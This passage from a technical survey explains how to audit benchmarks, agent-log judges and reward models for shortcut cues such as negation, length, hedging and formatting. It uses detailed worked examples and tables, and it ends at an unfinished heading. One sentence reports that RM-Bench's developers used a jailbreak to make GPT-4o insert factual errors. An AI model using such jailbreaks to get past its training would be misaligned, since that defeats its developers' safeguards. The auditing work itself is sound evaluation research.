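A classifier trained on HaluEval's labels would learn to treat short answers as accurate. On TruthfulQA, true answers are slightly longer than false ones (9.4 words against 8.6), so the same preference would slightly reduce its accuracy there. An auditor who tested the classifier only on held-out HaluEval answers would see excellent accuracy and have no reason to suspect that it relied on length.

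### Six features of an answer's wording

The binary version of TruthfulQA removes the multiple-choice tricks, but true and false answers can still differ in style. To measure this, Namjoo and colleagues computed six features of each answer:

- whether it opens with a negation, such as "No," or "There is no"
- how many negation words it contains
- the share of hedging words and phrases, such as "probably" or "might"
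- its length in words
- the average length of its words
- its variety of words (the number of different words divided by the total)

They fitted a logistic regression, which multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability with a sigmoid. They trained it on four fifths of the data and tested it on the rest, rotating until every answer had been in the test set once. They kept both answers to a question on the same side of each split. The regression reached the 68.9% accuracy mentioned earlier, with an AUROC of 0.715.

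Negation, the main cue, opens about 25% of the true answers but only 6% of the false ones. The word "no" occurs in 195 true answers and 49 false ones, and "nothing" in 61 true answers and no false ones. Accuracy falls to 58.2% without the two negation features, but only to 68.0% without hedging. Hedges are rare in both classes, at about 5 per 1,000 words in true answers and 2 in false ones.

True and false answers are equally common, so 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.06) = 81% of answers that open with a negation are true, compared with 0.75 / (0.75 + 0.94) = 44% of the others. A classifier trained on the opening alone would therefore assign an 81% probability of being true to any answer that opens with "No", including the false answer "No astronaut has ever walked on the Moon."

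A larger classifier can learn facts as well as style, but a negation at the start of a sentence is much easier to detect than a false claim about medicine or history. When style and factual accuracy predict the same label, the training data doesn't determine which one the classifier relies on. Lin and colleagues also label non-committal answers like "No comment" and "I don't know" as true. A classifier could therefore end up rewarding negation and slight hedging, even though reward models trained on human preferences often favour confidence.

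The accuracy of a question-blind classifier is a lower bound on how much the answers give away. With two equally common classes, the best accuracy that any classifier can get from a set of features is

(1 + D) / 2,

where D is the total variation distance, the largest gap between the share of true answers and the share of false answers that fit any one description in terms of those features. For the opening alone, D = 0.25 − 0.06 = 0.19, which gives 59.5%. An accuracy of 68.9% means that D is at least 0.38 for the six features. Chandak and colleagues point out that any single classifier gives only such a bound, and their own fine-tuned Qwen3-4B chose the right answer in 83% of the binary pairs without the question.

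But Qwen3-4B's 83% may reflect more than style. Many of TruthfulQA's answers are full sentences, and a language model can recognise that "You grow watermelons in your stomach" is false without seeing the question. Qwen3-4B also chose between two answers shown together, which is easier than labelling them one at a time. The six features contain no factual knowledge, so their 68.9% has to come from wording, but the extra 14 points could come from subtler style cues, knowledge or the format. An auditor who wants to measure a style cue should use a predictor too simple to know anything about the subject, and treat a stronger model's score as a mixture of these effects.

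### Audit-Prune

If the wording of a benchmark's answers reveals their labels, one can rewrite the answers, reweight them, or remove the worst pairs. Namjoo and colleagues chose removal, using an algorithm called Audit-Prune, because rewritten answers have to be checked again for accuracy.

1. **Score every pair.** For each feature, take the true answer's value minus the false answer's and divide by the feature's standard deviation. Do the same with the averages over all true and all false answers. The pair's score is the sum of |weight| × |gap| over the features for which the pair's gap has the same sign as the average gap. The weights are those of the logistic regression.
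2. **Remove** the pair with the highest score.
3. **Refit** the logistic regression on the remaining pairs, and recompute the gaps and the cross-validated AUROC.
4. **Stop** once the AUROC is no higher than a chosen threshold. Otherwise return to step 1.
5. **Add back.** Go through the removed pairs and restore any that keep the AUROC at or below the threshold. Repeat until no more can return.

For example, suppose the weights are 0.8 for negation count and 0.2 for length, and true answers on average have more negations and are longer. In one pair, the true answer is 2 standard deviations higher on negation count but 1 lower on length. Length adds nothing to its score because the true answer is the shorter one in this pair, contrary to the general pattern. The score is therefore 0.8 × 2 = 1.6.

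Refitting matters because removal can create new cues. Gururangan and colleagues warned that deleting every contradiction containing "no" makes the word a sign of the other two classes. In Audit-Prune, the average gap would change sign at that point, and the algorithm would start removing pairs of the opposite kind. A simpler variant that scored all pairs once and removed them in that order never got the AUROC below 0.583.

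With a threshold of 0.53, Audit-Prune kept 476 of the 790 pairs, including 89 that it had removed and then restored. On this subset, TruthfulQA-476, the six features have an accuracy of 52.2% and an AUROC of 0.528. On random subsets of the same size, their AUROC stays at about 0.715. The low AUROC on TruthfulQA-476 isn't independent evidence that the subset is clean, since the algorithm removed pairs until the AUROC reached that value.

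Pruning also changed what the benchmark covers. It kept only 6 of 22 pairs about superstitions and 1 of 10 about politics, but all 11 pairs in a category of location-dependent questions. The true answer to a question about a superstition is often that nothing happens, so the algorithm removed some pairs in which the negation was correct. The ranking of 14 language models on the pruned subset still correlated at 0.915 with their ranking on the full benchmark. The average for random subsets was 0.961, and 8% of them had a lower correlation than the pruned subset.

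### Classifiers trained before and after pruning

A better test of pruning is whether classifiers trained on the smaller set rely less on style. Namjoo and colleagues built SurfaceFlipped-131 to test this, using 131 new questions about misconceptions. They had a language model write the answers so that the false one opens with a negation, contains a hedge and is longer, while the true one is a short, plain statement. For a question about juice cleanses, the true answer is "Healthy organs eliminate toxins continuously without special diets", and the false one begins "Nothing cleanses accumulated toxins like fresh juice".

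For each of nine existing models, a logistic regression was trained on the model's internal representation of the answers, with the model's weights left unchanged. This was done with all 790 pairs, with random sets of 476, and with the pruned 476. The table shows how often each classifier scored the true answer higher. The p-values compare the full set with the pruned one.

| Model | All 790 pairs | Random 476 (average) | Pruned 476 | p |
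|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 26.7% | 24.2% | 45.0% | <0.001 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 42.7% | 40.4% | 63.4% | <0.001 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 43.5% | 33.2% | 58.0% | <0.001 |
| BGE-large | 34.4% | 34.7% | 45.8% | 0.008 |
| ModernBERT-base | 61.8% | 45.6% | 73.3% | 0.011 |
| BGE-Multi-Gemma2 | 63.4% | 63.4% | 68.7% | 0.21 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 58.8% | 44.4% | 63.4% | 0.29 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 47.3% | 51.3% | 51.9% | 0.43 |
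| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 58.8% | 49.2% | 57.3% | 0.85 |

Before pruning, the classifier built on Llama scored the false answer higher in almost three quarters of the pairs, which is much worse than guessing, so it clearly learned the style. The logistic regression on the six features alone got every pair wrong, as expected from how the set was made.

Pruning significantly improved five of the nine classifiers, although only the first three improvements would remain significant after a strict correction for nine comparisons. Two of the five, Llama at 45.0% and BGE-large at 45.8%, are indistinguishable from guessing after pruning, given only 131 pairs.

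The four classifiers that did not improve significantly were BGE-Multi-Gemma2 and the three Qwen models. Namjoo and colleagues suggest that unaffected classifiers typically did well already. This fits BGE-Multi-Gemma2 reasonably well, but Qwen2.5-0.5B was close to guessing before and after. Qwen2.5-3B scored 19 points higher with the pruned pairs than with random sets of the same size, so it may have benefited more than its p-value indicates.

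The flipped set is somewhat artificial, since many of its false answers are contorted sentences with two negations. A small model may misclassify these even if it has no stylistic bias. This could explain some of the low scores, but not the improvements, because the models and test sentences were the same before and after pruning. On a second set of 131 pairs, with answers written without regard to style, pruning did not significantly change the score of any of the nine classifiers, though a test of this size could easily miss a loss of a few points.

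### What an auditor can conclude

A stronger classifier may find cues that a weaker one missed, so a question-blind score near chance does not show that a dataset is free of shortcuts. GoldenSwag, a cleaned-up version of the sentence-completion benchmark HellaSwag, was harder than the original for models prompted with the options alone. But when Chandak and colleagues fine-tuned a classifier on the options, it scored 93% on GoldenSwag and 87% on HellaSwag.

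Other cues involve both parts of the input, so a question-blind classifier cannot find them. In SNLI, 8.8% of entailed hypotheses use only words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of other hypotheses. When Feng and colleagues gave a hypothesis-only classifier just the last noun of the premise, which ought to be useless, its accuracy rose from 70.1% to 74.6%. In a reward model's data, good answers might similarly repeat more of the question's words. An auditor can check for this by adding the word overlap between question and answer as a feature.

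A score well above chance shows that a cue exists, provided the predictor is too simple to judge the content, but it does not show that a particular reward model uses the cue. Srikanth and Rudinger compare a model to a student whose study examples make cheating possible. A student who never sees the questions can succeed only by cheating, but one who sees everything may still learn the subject. The evidence on language models is mixed. Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, found no sign that 12 language models relied on such shortcuts when they had the question as well as the options. Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, found that some models do rely on them, depending mainly on the dataset.

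## Does the trained judge use the cue? Moving it and scoring what it misses

To learn whether a trained model relies on a cue, an auditor has to experiment on the model itself and break the link between the cue and the correct label. The auditor can change which label is correct or move the cue, keeping the other fixed.

Srikanth and Rudinger took sentence pairs that a simple predictor had classified correctly and rewrote each premise until a different label applied. For example, the hypothesis that a girl is riding her ox in a desert contradicts a premise about a green field, but it follows from a premise in which the ox carries her through the Sahara. A classifier that relied only on the hypothesis would still predict "contradiction". They tested a RoBERTa classifier trained on the original SNLI data, and it predicted the new label in about 73% of 300 edited pairs. It did badly on only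 one kind of edit, from neutral to entailment, where it scored 42%. So it had mostly learned to use the premise, even though its training data contained cues that would have let it ignore the premise.

Xu and Gao did the reverse in a test they call cue following. Their judges identify the faulty step in an AI agent's log. They are not reward models and don't output a score, but when developers fine-tune them on labels, they can learn a shortcut from those labels just as a reward model can.

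### Adding text after the error

ALFAgent is an AI agent that plays text games about household tasks. In one log, it has to put a book on a sofa. At step 7 it notes that the drawer it opened is empty, but at step 8 it claims to have accounted for the book and heads for the sofa. A judge has to compare step 8 with the earlier steps to see that the claim is false.

The benchmark's developers produced such errors by adding an instruction to the agent's prompt at one step and then letting the run continue. For some reason, the continued steps contain actions and observations but no reasoning. In 310 of the 311 ALFAgent logs, the reasoning text therefore ends at the faulty step, so a rule that picks the last step with reasoning is 99.7% accurate without using the content of the text.

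Xu and Gao fine-tuned two small language models on these labels, twice each, and always tested them on tasks left out of their training. The fine-tuned judges scored 99.7–100%, compared with 58.8% for a prompted GPT-4.1. Xu and Gao then had another language model, which wasn't told which step was faulty, add a sentence of reasoning to every empty step after the error, giving a purpose for that step's action. The error stayed at the same step, but the reasoning now continued to the last step, step 30.

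| Judge | Original logs | Reasoning added after the error | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, prompted | 58.8% | 54.7% | −4.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, prompted | 57.2% | 48.2% | −9.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, prompted | 51.4% | 46.9% | −4.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned, run 1 | 99.7% | 64.0% | −35.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned, run 2 | 99.7% | 68.8% | −30.9 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, fine-tuned, run 1 | 100.0% | 2.3% | −97.7 |
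| Qwen2.5-1.5B, fine-tuned, run 2 | 99.7% | 0.6% | −99.0 |
| Classifier that reads one step at a time | 100.0% | 91.0% | −9.0 |

The added text could have hurt the judges' performance by making the input longer or by sounding like an error. The classifier in the last row of the table controls for this. It scores every step separately, so its scores can't depend on where the reasoning stops, and any loss must come from the added text itself. It lost 9.0 points, and Qwen3-8B lost 4.5 before fine-tuning. The text alone therefore explains at most about 9 of the 31 to 99 points that the fine-tuned judges lost.

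As another control, Xu and Gao added one bland sentence either to every step after the error or to every step before it. Only the sentences after the error move the point where reasoning stops. The second run of the 1.5-billion-parameter model lost 59.2 points when the sentences came after the error and none when they came before it. This is strong evidence that the position of the text mattered and not its content. The second run of Qwen3-8B is less informative because it lost only 1.3 points even when the sentences came after the error.

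### Depending on a cue without following it

If a judge simply picked the last step with reasoning, its answers should have moved to step 30. Xu and Gao measure this with a follow rate. They take the logs where the judge originally chose the cued step and compute the share where its answer moves to the newly cued step after the change.

The follow rate was at most 8.4% for every fine-tuned judge, but two of them had lost almost all their accuracy. An auditor who looked only at the follow rate would miss this and conclude that the judges hardly used the cue. The judges' wrong answers fell after the error, mostly towards the end of the log, and the smaller model often chose step 29. When Xu and Gao added the bland sentence instead, the follow rate was zero, and every correct answer that the fine-tuned Qwen3-8B lost moved to the step immediately after the error, where the original reasoning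 ended and the added text began. These judges had apparently learned something about the end of the reasoning, but not quite the rule that the auditors had in mind.

Auditors therefore need to report the change in accuracy alongside the follow rate, and compare it with the change for a predictor that can't see the cue. It also helps to count both the correct answers lost and those gained. With the added reasoning, GPT-4.1 lost 28 correct answers but gained 15, which looks like inconsistency on difficult cases. The fine-tuned judges each lost between 96 and 309 correct answers and gained one in total.

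A model can also pass the test because the edit didn't remove the cue. ALFAgent's logs contain a second cue, the wording of the faulty step, which is why the one-step classifier could find every error. Xu and Gao paraphrased the reasoning at that step to test whether judges rely on its wording. No judge's accuracy changed detectably, but the classifier, without retraining, still found the error in 273 of 285 paraphrased logs. Most of the cue had survived, so the result can rule out that judges depend on the exact phrasing, but not that they depend on what it conveys. It is also unclear whether the wording is an illegitimate cue. It may reveal how the error was injected, or it may state the mistake so plainly that a careful reader wouldn't need the other steps.

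### Gains, losses and residual accuracy

An auditor needs residual accuracy, the model's accuracy on the items that a cue-only predictor gets wrong, to measure how well the model judges when the cue doesn't help. Moving the cue doesn't show this.

Every test item falls into one of four groups: both the judge and the predictor are right, only the judge is right (a gain), only the predictor is right (a loss), or both are wrong. The judge's accuracy is the share of items in the "both right" group plus the gains. The predictor's accuracy is that same group plus the losses. Subtracting one from the other gives

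accuracy of judge − accuracy of cue-only predictor = gains − losses.

Items that the judge and the predictor both get right, or both get wrong, don't affect the difference between their scores. If their scores tie, we know only that each gets the same number of items right that the other gets wrong, and that number could be zero or large. In a set of 100 answer pairs where the longer answer is better 60 times, a predictor that always picks the longer answer gets 60 right.

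| Scorer | Right when the better answer is longer (of 60) | Right when it is shorter (of 40) | Accuracy | Gains | Losses | Residual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers longer answers | 60 | 0 | 60% | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Judges content, with errors | 36 | 24 | 60% | 24 | 24 | 60% |
| Guesses at random | 30 | 20 | 50% | 20 | 30 | 50% |
| Prefers shorter answers | 0 | 40 | 40% | 40 | 60 | 100% |

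The top two scorers have the same accuracy, and only the gains and losses show that one of them uses content. The bottom row shows why residual accuracy is not enough by itself. A scorer that prefers short answers gets every residual pair right, because those are the pairs in which the shorter answer is better, but its 60 losses show that it relies on length.

Xu and Gao found a real tie of this kind in AFTraj, a collection of agent logs introduced in *AgentForesight* (2026). The judge reads each log one turn at a time and, after each turn, either lets the run continue or raises an alarm and names the faulty turn. On 163 failed runs, GPT-4.1 named the right turn in 82, or 50.3%. A classifier that saw only the words of the current turn also got 82 right. Both were right on only 36 runs, so GPT-4.1 had 46 gains and 46 losses. GPT-4.1 was therefore right on 46 of the 81 runs the classifier missed,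 a residual accuracy of 56.8%, with a 95% interval from 45.8% to 67.6%.

The tie depends on how the dataset was built. Someone injected the error in 108 of the runs, and the agent made it unprompted in the other 55.

| Correct answers | Injected errors (108) | Natural errors (55) | All (163) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current-turn classifier | 71 (65.7%) | 11 (20.0%) | 82 (50.3%) |
| GPT-4.1 | 52 (48.1%) | 30 (54.5%) | 82 (50.3%) |

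The classifier leads by 19 on the injected errors and trails by 19 on the natural ones. If the two kinds counted equally, GPT-4.1 would be ahead by 8.5 points. The natural errors are the relevant ones for debugging real agents, and the classifier does poorly on them. Still, the table doesn't prove that injection makes errors easy to recognise, because the subject matter differs too. All the coding failures were injected, while most of the failures in the "agentic" category were natural. Within the agentic category, the classifier's advantage on injected errors shrank from 45.7 points to 12.5, and with only 68 failures that could be chance. The classifier had also trained on almost twice as many injected failures as natural ones.

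On another set of logs, from an agent that searches video clips, residual accuracy alone would have made GPT-4.1 look better than it was. Always guessing the final step missed 45 of 168 errors, and GPT-4.1 found 27 of those (60%). But it also missed 39 errors that the guess got right, so its overall accuracy was 7.1 points lower than that of always guessing the final step.

Residual accuracy is of little use on ALFAgent, where the last-step-with-reasoning rule gets only one log wrong. Even a large set of residual items rules out only the cue that the predictor used, so a model could get some of its residual accuracy from a different shortcut. When Feng and colleagues gave the hypothesis-only classifier the extra noun, it solved 15% of the SNLI examples it had otherwise got wrong.

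### Cues that need no labels

Fine-tuning on labels taught Xu and Gao's judges a cue that the prompted judges mostly ignored. Using fewer labels, or none, may not avoid the problem, because a language model also has cues of its own. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) reported that methods for extracting a model's knowledge without labels tend to find whatever feature is most prominent in its internal activations.

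Canavan and colleagues tested this with prompts, probes trained without labels, and probes trained on an unrelated easy task. They showed Llama 3.1 8B a correct and an incorrect solution to a GSM8K problem and made one of them, chosen at random, stand out. The added feature therefore carried no information about which solution was correct, so any consistent loss of accuracy measures how much a method depends on it. When the prompt mentioned that a professor had arrived at one solution's answer, most methods lost more than 10 points of accuracy. Extra punctuation changed the accuracy of most methods by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. Trusting a professor is often sensible, so relying on the professor's answer is a fault only in a judge that is supposed to check the solution itself.

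Their other datasets had two features that could each serve as the label, and the prompt specified which one to use. LIAR contains political statements labelled for factual correctness and for political leaning, which are uncorrelated. When the prompt specified factual correctness, every method except one that combined many probes produced labels that matched political leaning better. Civil Comments contains comments from news sites. When the prompt specified sexual explicitness, every method except one produced labels that matched toxicity about as well as sexual explicitness, or better. The exception was a prompting method that repeatedly feeds the model's own labels back to it as examples, so neither of the two exceptions worked on both datasets.

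Canavan and colleagues suggest that political leaning and toxicity are more salient to the model. Part of the explanation may be that an 8-billion-parameter model often can't determine whether a politician's claim is true. But that limitation alone would produce random labels, and these labels followed political leaning.

Length can be such a feature too. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, a blog post about the same experiments, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) name length as one reason unsupervised methods struggled to separate safe from malicious computer commands even after balanced training. An auditor who uses a prompted base model as the reference should therefore move the cue for that model as well, as Xu and Gao did with Qwen3-8B. Otherwise a bias the base model already had may look like something the trained judge learned from the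 labels, or go unnoticed because both models share it.

### Applying both tests to a reward model

A reward model scores answers rather than naming a step, so its judgment of a pair is the margin, the better answer's score minus the worse one's. In *DynaCF*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) change surface features of the better answer, such as its formatting, verbosity or tone, and leave the worse answer alone. They make the edits with fixed rules and, for mathematics and code, check that elements such as numbers survive. They record how far the margin moves and whether it becomes negative, meaning the reward model now prefers the worse answer. In a reward model with ordinary Bradley-Terry training, several kinds of surface edit shifted the margin substantially and reversed some preferences.

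Their measure was designed to adjust training, and an auditor should change it in two ways. It counts every negative margin after the edit as a reversal, even if the model already scored the worse answer higher before the edit, so an audit should include only pairs that the model originally ranked correctly. It also ignores the direction of the shift, which an audit should record, because a model that rewards length and one that penalizes it could get the same value when the edit shortens an answer.

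A reward model can depend on a cue even if changing the cue doesn't reverse its preference between two answers. Suppose the better answer leads by 3 points and removing its padding cuts the lead to 0.5. The preference hasn't reversed, but its predicted probability has dropped from 95% to 62%. In best-of-N sampling, losing 2.5 points could easily make a third candidate win. The auditor may also have changed the wrong feature. A reward model that favours bullet points may ignore extra sentences, even if length and bullet points go together in its training data. So the audit should report the average signed change in the margin as well as the reversals, and compare both with the effect of an edit of similar size that leaves the cue in place.

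Residual accuracy carries over more directly. The auditor fits the cue-only predictor on one set of questions and applies it to another. Guessing would score 50% on the pairs that the predictor gets wrong, so a score well below 50% suggests that the reward model is following the cue. Liu and colleagues report a similar result on RM-Bench, a benchmark that sorts its pairs by difficulty. A 4-billion-parameter reward model with ordinary training scored 91.3% on the easy pairs and 41.3% on the hard ones, where surface cues are a less reliable guide to quality. With only 50 residual pairs, though, a residual accuracy of 60% has a 95% interval from about 46% to 74%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing.

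Process reward models, which score each step of a solution instead of the whole answer, are the models most similar to Xu and Gao's judges. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) reports that these models often give high scores to plausible but wrong steps, and attributes this partly to training data with more correct steps than incorrect ones. An auditor can test them with almost the same design as ALFAgent, by altering the text around a wrong step, leaving the mistake in place, and checking whether the step's score changes.

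## Style-matched comparisons: changing one feature and holding the rest

Residual accuracy comes from pairs in which the cue points to the worse answer, and these pairs may be unusual in other ways. For example, if better answers are mostly long, the few short ones may come from harder questions, and a low score on them could reflect that difficulty rather than a preference for length. To separate style from quality, an auditor needs comparisons in which only one varies or the two vary independently.

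Auditors can rewrite an answer in another style, write both correct and incorrect answers in each of several styles, or select real votes that went against the suspected style. An invented example shows how to weigh style against quality.

### How style alone can earn 70%

In 700 of 1,000 pairs, the better answer is more hedged. A reward model picks the better answer in 85% of these pairs and in 35% of the other 300.

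| Pairs | Reward model | "Pick the hedged answer" |
|---|---|---|
| Better answer more hedged (700) | 595 right (85%) | 700 right (100%) |
| Better answer less hedged (300) | 105 right (35%) | 0 right (0%) |
| All 1,000 pairs | 700 right (70%) | 700 right (70%) |
| Average of the two groups | 60% | 50% |

The reward model ties with a rule that ignores quality. If we weight the two groups equally, the model scores 60% and the rule 50%, so the model responds to something other than hedging. But when hedging and quality conflict, the model scores 35%, well below chance, so hedging usually outweighs quality in those cases.

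We can estimate the contributions of quality and hedging if we assume that the margin follows a bell curve of the same width in both groups, and that hedging shifts it up in one group and down equally far in the other. An accuracy of 85% then means the average margin is 1.04 standard deviations above zero, and 35% means it is 0.39 below. The midpoint, 0.33, is the contribution of quality. Half the distance between the two averages, 0.71, is the contribution of hedging, which is about twice as large. On pairs with equal hedging, the model would be correct about 63% of the time.

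The smaller group also limits how precise the audit can be. For n independent pairs, the 95% interval around an accuracy p is roughly

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n).

With 300 pairs and an accuracy near 50%, the 95% confidence interval is ±5.7 points. At 35% accuracy it is ±5.4 points, so the interval runs from about 30% to 40% and excludes the 50% expected from guessing. At 46% accuracy, the interval would include 50%. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many pairs. If only 5% of the available pairs are conflicts, an auditor has to go through about 6,000 to find 300.

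It also helps to decide in advance how large a difference would matter. In *ValueBlindBench*, Chang, Zhu and Chen (2026) tested language models that rate the reasoning behind investment decisions. They decided before scoring to infer no bias if brief but correct rationales scored within 0.3 points of ordinary ones, and a bias towards verbosity if the brief ones scored more than 0.5 points lower.

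### Rewriting one answer

A counterfactual rewrite changes one style feature of an answer and keeps the content the same. For example, an auditor can put "I'm not entirely sure, but" in front of a correct statement about the boiling point of water and compare the two scores. Both versions answer the same question and make the same claim, so neither the question's difficulty nor the answer's accuracy can explain any difference in score.

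Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, describe the average of such differences as an average treatment effect, a term from research on medical treatments:

effect = average of [r(answer with the feature) − r(same answer without it)].

A simpler method is to subtract the average score of all unhedged answers in a dataset from the average score of all hedged ones, but this doesn't remove confounds. If very negative texts contain more typos, as in an example from Reber and colleagues, the measured effect of sentiment will include the effect of typos.

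A feature's effect on the reward can depend on which answers the auditor starts with. Adding a hedge to a plain statement of fact may lower the reward more than removing one from a cautious answer about an unsettled question raises it. Reber and colleagues therefore distinguish the effect on answers that already have the feature from the effect on those that lack it. They found that the two can differ substantially, and an auditor who rewrites in only one direction measures only one of them.

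To judge whether a style effect is large, an auditor can compare it with the same model's average reward gap between correct and incorrect answers. Malik and colleagues use a similar idea in one part of their benchmark, which has 102 prompts with several equally good answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model earns part of its score there if the gap between correct and incorrect answers exceeds the spread among the correct ones.

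### Rewriting twice

Auditors usually use a language model for the rewriting, and it may change more than they asked for, such as by correcting spelling, smoothing the prose or dropping a qualification. The reward model may then respond to these changes instead of the intended one.

Reber and colleagues demonstrated this with a feature that should hardly matter to a reward model: whether a film review begins with a vowel. They added typos to reviews that did, then asked GPT-4o to change the opening and nothing else. It corrected the typos as well. They then had it rewrite the new version back to the original kind of opening. For one review, the scores were:

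| Version | Begins with a vowel | Typos | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | Yes | −7.6 |
| Rewrite | No | No | −5.6 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite | Yes | No | −5.6 |

If we compare the original with its rewrite, starting with a vowel appears to lower the score by 2 points. If we compare the two rewritten versions, which is called the double rewrite, it has no effect. Both versions have been through the rewriter, so any other changes it makes affect both scores and cancel when we subtract. Reber and colleagues repeated the experiment with increasing numbers of typos. The estimates from single rewrites and from simply comparing averages fell further below zero, while the estimate from double rewrites stayed close to zero.

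The paper proves that the double rewrite gives the right answer on average under two assumptions. The unintended changes must follow the same distribution in both directions of rewriting, and their effect on the score must simply add to the effect of everything else. The paper does not claim that these assumptions always hold.

A double rewrite, which compares an answer rewritten once with the same answer rewritten twice, can fail in several ways. A rewriter that shortens an answer has to delete something, and when it lengthens the result again without access to the original, it may make up different details. The two versions then differ in content as well as length. Unintended changes may also accumulate in the version that has been rewritten twice. And a reward model might penalise a hedge more heavily in polished prose than in a sloppy original. The double rewrite would then correctly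 measure the hedge's effect in polished prose, which may not be the effect the auditor wanted to measure.

The third version is useful even to an auditor who doesn't trust the correction. It should have the same style feature as the original, so if the two get different scores on average, the rewriter has changed something else that affects the score. Reber and colleagues found such a difference when they rewrote answers from Anthropic's HH data for sentiment and scored them with another reward model. The additional cost is small, since both rounds of rewriting for 25,000 film reviews cost them about $60.

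### Human checks of equivalence

The double rewrite can remove the average effect of a rewriter's habits, but it doesn't check whether two versions still make the same claims. Reber and colleagues judged this by reading the output. They say this isn't too difficult in practice but acknowledge that it is ultimately subjective.

A more formal check would give people a random sample of pairs without telling them which version is the original. They would say whether either version makes a claim the other lacks, whether both are still correct (or still incorrect), and whether the style feature has changed. At least two people should judge each pair so the auditor can report how often they agree. The auditor would then publish the failure rate and repeat the analysis without the failed pairs.

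If people find no failures in 100 rewrites, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3%. Suppose 3% of rewrites turn a correct answer into an incorrect one, and each of these errors lowers the score by 5 points. The average score would then fall by 0.15 points even if the reward model had no style preference. This hardly matters if the measured effect is 2 points, but it could account for most of an effect of 0.2 points.

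### Crossing correctness with style

Counterfactual rewrites measure how much style changes a score. To test whether style can make an incorrect answer outscore a correct one, an auditor can rewrite two such answers to the same question in several styles and compare every version of one with every version of the other. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) built *RM-Bench*, a benchmark of this kind with 1,327 prompts about chat, safety, mathematics and code.

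GPT-4o wrote most of the answers, both correct and incorrect. For chat, the developers used a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's training) to make GPT-4o insert factual errors into correct answers. Human annotators then checked that the original answers were correct and that the altered ones contained the errors. For mathematics and code, the developers sampled several answers and kept one that passed an automatic check and one that failed. For safety prompts, the better answer refuses a harmful request or helps with one that only sounds harmful.

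GPT-4o tends to write long answers with Markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points. The developers kept these, had GPT-4o remove the formatting to get a detailed plain version, and then had it summarise that to get a concise one. Three versions of each answer make nine comparisons per prompt:

| | Wrong, concise | Wrong, detailed | Wrong, detailed with Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct, concise** | Normal | Hard | Hard |
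| **Correct, detailed** | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| **Correct, detailed with Markdown** | Easy | Easy | Normal |

Hard accuracy is the average accuracy over the three cells where the correct answer has the plainer style. The easy cells use the same questions and answers with the styles swapped, so question difficulty can't explain a gap between easy and hard accuracy.

Averaging the margins over all nine cells of the grid also separates quality from style, if each score is the sum of a quality term and a style term. Every style occurs three times among the correct answers and three times among the wrong ones, so the style terms cancel and only the quality gap remains. They don't cancel in the same way for accuracy, because accuracy records only which answer scored higher. A reward model that always scored elaborate answers far higher would get 100% on the easy cells and 0% on the hard ones.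 If it got 75% on the normal ones, its average accuracy would be 58%.

Some results from 2024 show how much the average can hide:

| Scorer | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% | 70.1% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% | 69.5% |
| BTRM-Qwen2-7B | 90.7% | 69.7% | 34.5% | 64.9% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% | 64.8% |

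The bottom two models have almost the same average but opposite preferences. SOLAR did better when the correct answer was plainer, so its hard accuracy, the highest in the table, partly reflects a preference for plain answers. A high score can come from the opposite bias, as with residual accuracy, so an auditor should report easy accuracy next to hard accuracy.

The styles don't match perfectly, however. Detailed chat answers average 351 tokens when correct and 406 when wrong, so a preference for length lowers accuracy even in one of the "normal" cells. The difference in length between styles also varies a lot by subject. The Markdown version is about 11 times as long as the concise one for correct chat answers, 15 times for safety and 2.3 times for mathematics, but only 1.3 times for code. Low hard accuracy on code is therefore weaker evidence of a preference for length than low hard accuracy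 on chat.

Summarising can also change an answer's quality, by leaving out the error in a wrong answer or something the user needed in a correct one. Annotators checked the original pairs of chat answers before GPT-4o restyled them, so a careful audit would have people check the concise versions too. *AdaJudge* (2026), for example, still uses the benchmark in its original form.

### Conflicts in real votes

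An auditor can avoid the rewriter by looking for style-conflict pairs in existing human votes. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) built a test set called Arena-StyleConflict this way in *BiasReducer*, a paper mainly about editing a reward model's final layer to reduce its biases. They started from a public collection of 140,000 comparisons in which people voted between answers by two language models, and kept single-turn English conversations that had a clear winner and weren't about code. From these they selected 1,000 pairs in which one answer was at least 1.3 times as long as the other and had at least as much Markdown formatting, but the voter preferred the shorter one.

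These are real answers from language models to questions people asked, so they contain no artifacts from rewriting. But voters preferred the shorter answer in every pair, so a reward model could again score high by favouring brevity. A second set could complement this one, with the same differences in length and formatting but with voters preferring the longer answer. Accuracy on the first set would then correspond to hard accuracy in RM-Bench, and accuracy on the second to easy accuracy, though unlike in RM-Bench the two sets would contain different questions.

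Selecting pairs by their votes also raises the share of mistaken votes. Suppose that 1,500 pairs meet the length and formatting conditions, that the longer answer is really better in 1,000 of them, and that one vote in five is mistaken. Voters prefer the shorter answer correctly in 400 pairs and by mistake in 200. A third of the 600 selected labels are therefore wrong, so a perfect judge would score only 67%. If the longer answer were better in 80% of the 1,500 pairs, a perfect judge would score 50%.

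So we can't treat 100% as the attainable score on Arena-StyleConflict, or 50% as proof of a style preference. Scores far below 50% are harder to explain by mistaken votes. With the same error rate, a perfect judge would score 20% only if the longer answer were really better in about 94% of the pairs. An auditor could estimate the highest attainable score by asking several new people to vote on each selected pair.

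### JudgeBiasBench

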